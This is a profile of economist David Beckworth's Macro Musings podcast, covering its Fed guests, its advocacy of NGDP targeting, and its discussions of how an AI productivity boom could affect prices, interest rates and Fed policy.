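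Beckworth asked Bullard whether banks would resist giving up reserves when the Fed tried to shrink its balance sheet, since the Fed was paying them more on reserves than they could earn on one-month Treasury bills and new rules treated the two as equally safe. Bullard said he hadn't thought about it. He pointed out that banks as a group must hold whatever reserves exist, but called the question interesting and said the Fed would look at it.

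### Mary Daly, 2024

Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, recorded an episode in front of Mercatus staff in May 2024. Her office had made contact first. Bullard had left the Fed by then, and Beckworth asked Daly whether anyone there still advocated NGDP targeting.

She wouldn't discuss individual colleagues. In the excerpt Beckworth later included in *The Fed Framework Review*, a Mercatus Center compilation episode from early 2025, she said officials had considered the alternatives in their previous review and the framework they chose was still "a really winning proposition." She said they would think about NGDP targeting if someone could show that it produced better results. Beckworth told her that Mercatus was preparing a set of policy briefs, and she asked him to send them, joking about the likely title.

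Daly was friendly, but she conceded only that the Fed would listen. Beckworth didn't press her on whether the existing framework had contributed to the inflation of 2021–22, though he had argued elsewhere that it had. In the 2024 retrospective, he said his approach is to know the material and "let the guests run with it." This probably helps explain why officials accept his invitations, but it also means they don't have to defend much.

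### Guests who disagree

An anonymous reader commented on the launch post that the guests, except for Kimball, ranged "from merely right-wing to far right-wing." Selgin replied that he would rather eat a toad for breakfast every day than hear himself described that way. The description was unfair to several of the guests, but the first list leaned toward economists who favor free markets.

Beckworth quickly widened the range of guests. In July 2016, according to the show's Mercatus Center (2016) feed, he talked to Mark Thoma, who wrote the blog *Economist's View*, Robert Hall of Stanford, David Andolfatto of the St. Louis Fed, and Joseph Gagnon, who had helped make the case for the Fed's bond purchases while working there. Readers of the launch post had also asked for Gauti Eggertsson and Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary. Both eventually came on, and *Macro Musings podcast*, a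 notice on Summers's website, lists NGDP targeting among the topics he and Beckworth discussed. More recent guests have served under both Trump and Joe Biden. One listener complained on Castbox that guests describe an economy that behaves as modern monetary theory predicts but never acknowledge the theory, which holds that inflation, not a shortage of money, limits what a government with its own currency can spend.

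Guests' views vary less on NGDP targeting, which Beckworth himself advocates. The 2025 compilation has clips from nine guests, and seven of them favor some form of it. The other two are Daly and Charlie Evans, a former president of the Chicago Fed. In late 2023 Beckworth asked Evans whether the Fed might discuss NGDP targeting as a solution to inflation caused by supply shocks. "I was right with you until you said solution," Evans answered. He expected officials to discuss it, along with many other indicators, and said he preferred to judge policy by its outcomes. Beckworth went further than Evans had, telling listeners afterwards that this implied a flexible approach "like nominal GDP targeting" might serve the Fed better.

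Beckworth read out objections to NGDP targeting from Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair. At a Cato Institute conference in September 2022, Powell had said that it was not the right way to meet the Fed's two goals and would be very hard to explain to the public. Selgin, who supports the policy, replied that stable nominal income was an ideal and that difficulty in explaining a good policy was no reason to reject it. He also dismissed a critical study by the Swedish economist Lars Svensson as a set of fallacies, and the episode included no clip of Svensson defending it. Beckworth was open about wanting to influence the Fed's review, and the episode is best heard as an argument for one side. Eggertsson, another supporter, shared Powell's concern that the policy might be hard to explain, according to a post on Econlib about a different Beckworth interview.

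### The chatbot, the videos and the newsletter

By May 2024 the show had its own chatbot, the Macro Musebot. Mercatus had been urging its departments to use AI, and Beckworth copied the idea from Cowen, who had released a chatbot to go with his book on the greatest economist of all time. The Musebot runs on ChatGPT and draws on the show's transcripts, so people can search hundreds of hours of conversation for a guest, a topic or a paper mentioned. Daly's staff used it to prepare her for her interview. Beckworth once asked it how a mainstream macroeconomist might also be a Molinist, a follower of a sixteenth-century Jesuit's account of divine providence, and thought the answer remarkable.

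The podcast added video in June 2024 at the urging of Sam Alburger, one of its producers, who also taught Beckworth to edit short clips for Instagram. Full episodes moved to a dedicated YouTube channel in early 2026.

Beckworth's Substack newsletter, *Macroeconomic Policy Nexus*, has taken over the role of his old blog. The podcast's page was advertising the newsletter by March 2025. The newsletter has a section for the podcast, but Beckworth also publishes his own commentary there and conversations recorded outside the show. In *Kevin Warsh and the Future of the Fed* (Beckworth, 2026), for example, he talked to Tom Hoenig, a Mercatus colleague who ran the Kansas City Fed while Warsh was a Fed governor, about what to expect from Warsh as chair.

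### Reach and effect

Few audience figures for the show are public. In March 2026 it had 3,771 subscribers and 104,806 plays on Castbox, or about 194 plays per episode, but most people listen to podcasts on other apps. The show's social media posts drew nearly a million impressions in 2024. Impressions count how often posts appear on screens, so they are a poor measure of how many people listen.

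The podcast has reached senior central bankers. While Richard Clarida was the Fed's vice chair, he told Beckworth several times that he loved the podcast, which his wife had recommended. He also invited Beckworth to his office to make the case for NGDP targeting. When they met again after the pandemic, Clarida joked that he had never received flowers, even though the Fed had returned NGDP to its old path in 2021, as Beckworth wanted. The Fed then overshot the path by a wide margin. Isabel Schnabel, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, sent the show a photograph of its NGDP targeting mug in her office.

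The show has also reached people early in their careers. Zachary Mazlish, an economist at Oxford, and Marijn Bolhuis of the International Monetary Fund had both listened for years before appearing as guests. Joe Hazell, another guest, had followed Beckworth since his blogging days. At a conference in late 2024, a student interrupted Beckworth's conversation with Bullard and the Fed governor Christopher Waller to say that he or she was majoring in economics because of the podcast. Most of these stories come from Beckworth himself, and people who dislike a show rarely tell its host. Still, few hosts of economics podcasts can name listeners like these. The show's success has also led some people to take Beckworth, who still publishes research, for a journalist, which he says crushes his heart.

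The podcast's effect on policy is much harder to find. The 2024–25 review of the Fed's framework was the clearest test, because Mercatus campaigned around it with seven policy briefs, an explanatory video and the compilation episode. At a minimum, Beckworth wanted the Fed to keep some promise to make up for past misses, but it dropped that promise in August 2025. Powell plainly knew the argument, since he had named Mercatus in his 2022 remarks as one of the "home courts" of nominal income targeting, but he rejected the policy anyway. Bullard, the most sympathetic official, credited his own research for his change of mind.

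Policy has lately moved closer to Beckworth's views on how the Fed controls interest rates. Under Warsh, the Fed has set up a task force on its balance sheet, which Beckworth discussed in 2026 with Selgin and Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chair. He had already covered the subject at length on the podcast. But central banks in Europe and Australia had already begun changing their systems, and Miran, Nelson and others who were closer to the decision were pressing for a smaller balance sheet. The podcast gave them a place to work out the details in public, which may have helped, but no official has said that it changed Fed policy.

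## Productivity booms and artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence is the reason Beckworth has returned to the problem of productivity surges. George Selgin first taught him NGDP targeting as a way to deal with them. If AI lets firms produce much more with the same resources, the Fed will have to choose between letting prices fall and keeping them rising by 2% a year.

### The productivity norm

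Selgin set out his own answer, the productivity norm, in *Less Than Zero* (1997). Under this norm, the central bank keeps total spending steady, so prices fall when productivity rises and rise when it drops. The alternative is to create enough new money to hold prices up. Jang explains in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* why Selgin thought this dangerous. The new money enters through credit markets and pushes interest rates below their natural level. Firms then borrow for projects that would otherwise be unprofitable, and many of the projects fail once prices and rates adjust. Beckworth's criticism of the Fed's easy policy in 2003–05 follows the same reasoning.

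Selgin's favorable example is the period Beckworth studied in his 2007 article on deflation after the Civil War. Between 1873 and 1896, American prices fell by nearly 30%, or about 1.5% a year, while output and real wages rose. Even so, many indebted farmers wanted the government to increase the money supply, because crop prices were falling while their loan payments stayed the same. Beckworth returned to the period on Macro Musings in November 2025, when he and the monetary historian Bryan Cutsinger discussed it alongside the possibility of rapid productivity growth from AI.

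If AI raised real growth from 2% to 5% a year while the Fed was keeping NGDP on a path that rises by 4% a year, the Fed could leave the path's growth rate at 4%, raise it to 7% at once, or raise it by half a point each year until it reached 7%.

| Path for NGDP | Inflation | Prices after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4% | About −1% a year | 9% lower |
| Goes to 7% at once | About 2% a year | 21% higher |
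| Climbs from 4% to 7% by half a point a year | −1% at first, 2% from the seventh year | 9% higher |

Real income grows by 5% a year in all three cases. If dollar incomes grow by 4%, people get some of that gain as dollar income and the rest through lower prices. The growth rate of dollar income matters more for existing debts. If it is 7%, borrowers with fixed payments gain, while lenders are repaid in dollars that buy less each year. If it stays at 4%, borrowers have the income they planned on, and lenders share in the boom through falling prices.

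Selgin would keep the path where it was, while Beckworth has taken both sides. The gradual updates he described to the Hoover Institution in January 2025 would eventually bring inflation back to 2%. But in a later newsletter post, according to Jang, he considered what the Fed should do if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do) raised real growth to 6%. He proposed holding nominal income growth at about 4% and letting prices fall by 2% a year. He argued that forcing prices up by 2% a year instead would take aggressive monetary expansion and could feed asset bubbles.

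A slow enough update partly reconciles the two positions. In the last row of the table, prices fall for two years and stay flat in the third before inflation returns. But if the Fed always returns to 2% inflation, it still eventually does what Selgin opposed. The forecasts behind Beckworth's NGDP gap cannot settle the disagreement either. Forecasters would predict 4% NGDP growth if they thought the Fed would let prices fall, and 7% if they thought it would defend 2% inflation, so either policy would look neutral once people expected it. The case for holding the path is strongest in the first years of a boom, when most people are still bound by contracts they signed before it.

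### One firm in a hundred

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia who came to economics partly through Beckworth's blog, has a newer argument for letting prices fall. Beckworth interviewed him on 31 March 2026 for the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The argument comes from a paper Halperin wrote with Daniele Caratelli on menu costs, the fixed costs of changing a price, such as printing a new menu or paying staff to replace store labels.

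Halperin imagined a town with a hundred firms, one of which becomes more productive. Suppose every firm charges $100 and the productive one should now charge half as much as the rest. If the central bank insists on an average price of $100, that firm must cut its price to $50.25 and the other 99 must raise theirs to $100.50. All hundred pay the menu cost. If the central bank holds total spending steady instead, the productive firm cuts its price to $50, the other 99 keep theirs at $100, and the average falls to $99.50.

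The textbook model that economists have used to justify inflation targeting leads to the opposite advice. It assumes that firms get chances to change their prices at random times, regardless of how much they want to. Halperin thinks menu costs fit the evidence better. Alberto Cavallo, who collects prices from retailers' websites, found that firms tend to ignore small shocks and respond to large ones, as they would if each change cost something. Firms also changed prices more often during the pandemic. Halperin acknowledged that economists still disagree about this, and that nobody has compared sticky prices directly with sticky wages, debts or information to see which matters most.

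AI poses a problem for the example because it may affect most firms at once. If all hundred firms doubled their productivity, their relative prices would not need to change, and they could all keep charging $100 while wages doubled. If spending stayed on a steady path instead, every firm would have to pay to cut its price. The menu-cost argument therefore works only if AI's gains are uneven. They may well be, since Jang expects software to become nearly free while housing and restaurant meals stay expensive.

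Beckworth puts more weight on wages and debts. He recalled that when he worked in academia, the faculty accepted years without raises while inflation eroded their pay, but would have been outraged by an equal cut in their dollar salaries. This resistance to pay cuts is a good reason to prevent dollar incomes from falling, but a weaker reason to prefer 4% growth in spending to 7%, because employers have much less trouble raising wages than cutting them.

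Beckworth asked Halperin whether technology might eventually make prices and contracts flexible. Halperin suggested that electronic shelf labels could make price changes cheap and that AI agents could shop for people without sharing their biases. Beckworth doubted that this would be enough. He said people will always think in dollars and pointed out that the market for ordinary Treasury bonds is far larger than the market for inflation-adjusted ones. But people who think in dollars can still leave decisions to software that doesn't share that bias. And if AI does most of the work, wages will make up less of people's income, leaving debts as the main reason to keep spending predictable.

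He was uneasy about letting AI handle his shopping, contracting and investing. He wondered whether he would then just be at home painting, and hoped there was more to life than that.

### The Citrini essay

In February 2026 an essay by Citrini, written as a memo from June 2028, described an economy in which AI had destroyed demand. In its scenario, companies replace software engineers, analysts and middle managers with AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so companies sell less and cut costs by buying more AI. Output keeps growing, but so little of the income goes to workers that Citrini called the result "ghost GDP". Stock prices fell around the time the essay spread, though Beckworth said only that it had allegedly moved the market.

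Beckworth told Halperin that the story didn't make economic sense. He relied on a reply by the economist Alex Imas, who tried to produce the collapse in several formal models. In one, income moves from workers to owners of capital, who spend less of each extra dollar. In another, the economy suffers secular stagnation, a lasting shortage of demand. In a third, workers lose the income they would have saved, and the stock of capital shrinks. Beckworth thought all of them needed extreme assumptions and left out how institutions and policy adapt. If AI caused mass unemployment, he expected public unrest, political movements and pressure on Congress to send people checks.

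Halperin objected instead that everything the economy produces is somebody's income, so the money has to go somewhere. That is true, but it doesn't guarantee that the economy will produce as much as it could. If the owners of AI companies try to save most of their new income and nobody borrows it, sales fall and income falls with them. Lower interest rates or a credible spending target could prevent this, which is why Beckworth's framework is a better reply to Citrini than Halperin's accounting argument.

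Even a steady path for NGDP would not determine who gets the income. According to Jang, Beckworth described falling prices as a simpler and more elegant way to share AI's benefits than taxing the gains and redistributing them. Jang liked the idea but objected that a company with a monopoly on the best AI could keep its prices up as its costs fell, and that people with no income can't buy even cheap goods. Halperin was also more cautious than Beckworth. He told Beckworth that monetary policy could avoid making the transition worse but that sharing the gains was a job for fiscal policy, and he knew of little work on how to do it.

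Beckworth's expectation that Congress would step in is plausible, given how quickly it sent out money in 2020. But the pandemic was sudden and hit nearly everyone, while AI might eliminate jobs one occupation at a time, and the first people to lose theirs could wait years for help.

### What interest rates imply

Halperin wrote another paper with Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish on what financial markets should do if investors expect transformative AI, which they define as AI that speeds up growth about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Their rough benchmark is 30% growth a year. They argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after expected inflation is subtracted, would rise a great deal. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. In the simplest version,

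real interest rate = ρ + g / σ

where ρ measures how impatient people are, g is expected growth and σ is their willingness to shift spending between years. If σ is 1, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 5% raises the real rate by 3 points. Beckworth added that the return on capital works in the same direction, because companies that expect high profits from AI borrow more to invest.

Fear of extinction would also raise interest rates, since people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. Beckworth responded by asking whether the eventual death of the universe implied very high rates, and Halperin said they would be infinite at that horizon. Beckworth appears to have taken no public position on AI safety, and the Mercatus Center list of his work includes nothing on the subject.

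On the morning of the interview, the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75%. Halperin said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal historical range, and he attributed much of the rise since the pandemic to the fight against inflation. He concluded that markets did not expect 30% growth in the next few decades with great confidence, but he thought something like the late 1990s was quite possible in the meantime. Stock prices were consistent with this view. An investor told The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, that the valuations of leading AI companies implied about 1.5 points of extra productivity growth a year for five to ten years.

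The test works much better for a confident forecast than for a modest probability. If investors were sure of 30% growth, a bond that pays nothing until it matures in 30 years would be worth almost nothing today. A 10% chance of such growth would lower the bond's price by about 10%, which would raise its yield by only 0.35 percentage points a year. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points. A yield of 2.75% is therefore consistent with investors giving transformative AI a one-in-ten chance, but hard to reconcile with their thinking it more likely than not. Sumner, discussing the interview, also noted a rival view that an AI boom could lower interest rates. That might happen if most of the gains went to people already rich enough to save them.

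Beckworth accepted Halperin's reading, saying, "Sadly, we don't have those high real rates yet." He hoped to live to 120 in good health and see his great-grandchildren. When Halperin suggested that land might become expensive if everything else became abundant, Beckworth said it could be useful to buy some, even a plot in the country.

Beckworth had been interviewing people about AI for more than a year by then. In December 2024, he and Mazlish discussed asset prices and the best monetary policy for a fast-growing economy on his podcast, Macro Musings. Dean Ball, a Mercatus research fellow, came on the show in March 2025 to explain recent developments in AI and their policy implications. Ben Harris of the Brookings Institution discussed AI for five minutes at the end of a July 2025 episode, and returned in 2026 to talk about whether faster growth could fix the national debt.

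Higher interest rates complicate that hope. Growth increases tax revenue and shrinks the existing debt, which Halperin put at roughly 90% of GDP, relative to the economy. But the government has to refinance its debt about every six years at current rates. If σ is 1, rates and growth rise equally and new debt becomes no easier to carry. At Halperin's own estimate of 0.7, 3 extra points of growth would raise rates by 4.3 points, and the difference would eventually cost the government another 1.2% of GDP a year. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimated that a once-in-a-generation productivity boom could cut deficits by about 5% of GDP by 2036, but that side effects of AI, such as longer lives, could cancel more than half of that. Beckworth told Halperin that the federal government should rein in deficits whether or not the boom arrives.

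### Whether AI justifies lower rates now

Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in 2026, has argued that AI gives the Fed less reason to hold back growth, because an economy that can produce more can grow quickly without inflation. In a December 2025 interview quoted in GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes". His precedent is Alan Greenspan, who as Fed chair resisted raising rates in the mid-1990s because he saw a productivity boom before it showed up clearly in the data.

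Other Fed officials disagreed. Governor Michael Barr rejected AI as a reason to cut rates. In his speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026), St. Louis Fed president Musalem said that AI was already adding to demand, while productivity gains had yet to appear in the national figures. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reported that several colleagues also saw clearer signs of AI investment driving up demand for workers, equipment and infrastructure.

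The Chicago Fed compared a productivity boom that people expect with one that surprises them. A surprise boom lowers costs and inflation without giving anyone a reason to spend in advance, so the Fed can cut rates. If people expect the boom, they start spending their future income before the economy can produce the extra goods, and the Fed has to raise rates. The mid-1990s boom under Greenspan was a surprise. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) points out that business leaders now take an AI boom for granted more than they did the earlier one. The Greenspan precedent is also a poor argument for cuts because, as The Overshoot notes, interest rates were higher during that boom than they are now.

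The productivity figures so far offer little support for Warsh's case. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?*, productivity grew by 0.32% over the four quarters to the end of 2025. In August 2026, The Overshoot still found that new software had done little to raise standard measures of technological progress. Such measures can miss a boom in its early stages, as they did in Greenspan's time, and Warsh has set up a task force on productivity and jobs to study the question. But if a boom is still hard to find in the data, it can't be lowering inflation much.

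Beckworth doesn't seem to have said publicly whether AI justifies cutting rates, but his other views suggest he is unlikely to agree with Warsh that it does. He agreed with Halperin that rapid productivity growth raises real interest rates, and since 2009 he has blamed the Fed for keeping money too loose during an earlier productivity boom. Spending in 2026 was also somewhat above his own benchmark for NGDP.

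On Selgin's fixed path, a productivity boom might not require the Fed to change rates. The interest rate people pay is roughly the real rate plus expected inflation. If σ is 1 and expected growth rises by 3 points, the real rate rises by 3 points while inflation falls from 2% to −1%, and the two changes cancel out. If the Fed instead keeps inflation at 2%, as Beckworth's gradual update eventually would, rates have to end up 3 points higher.
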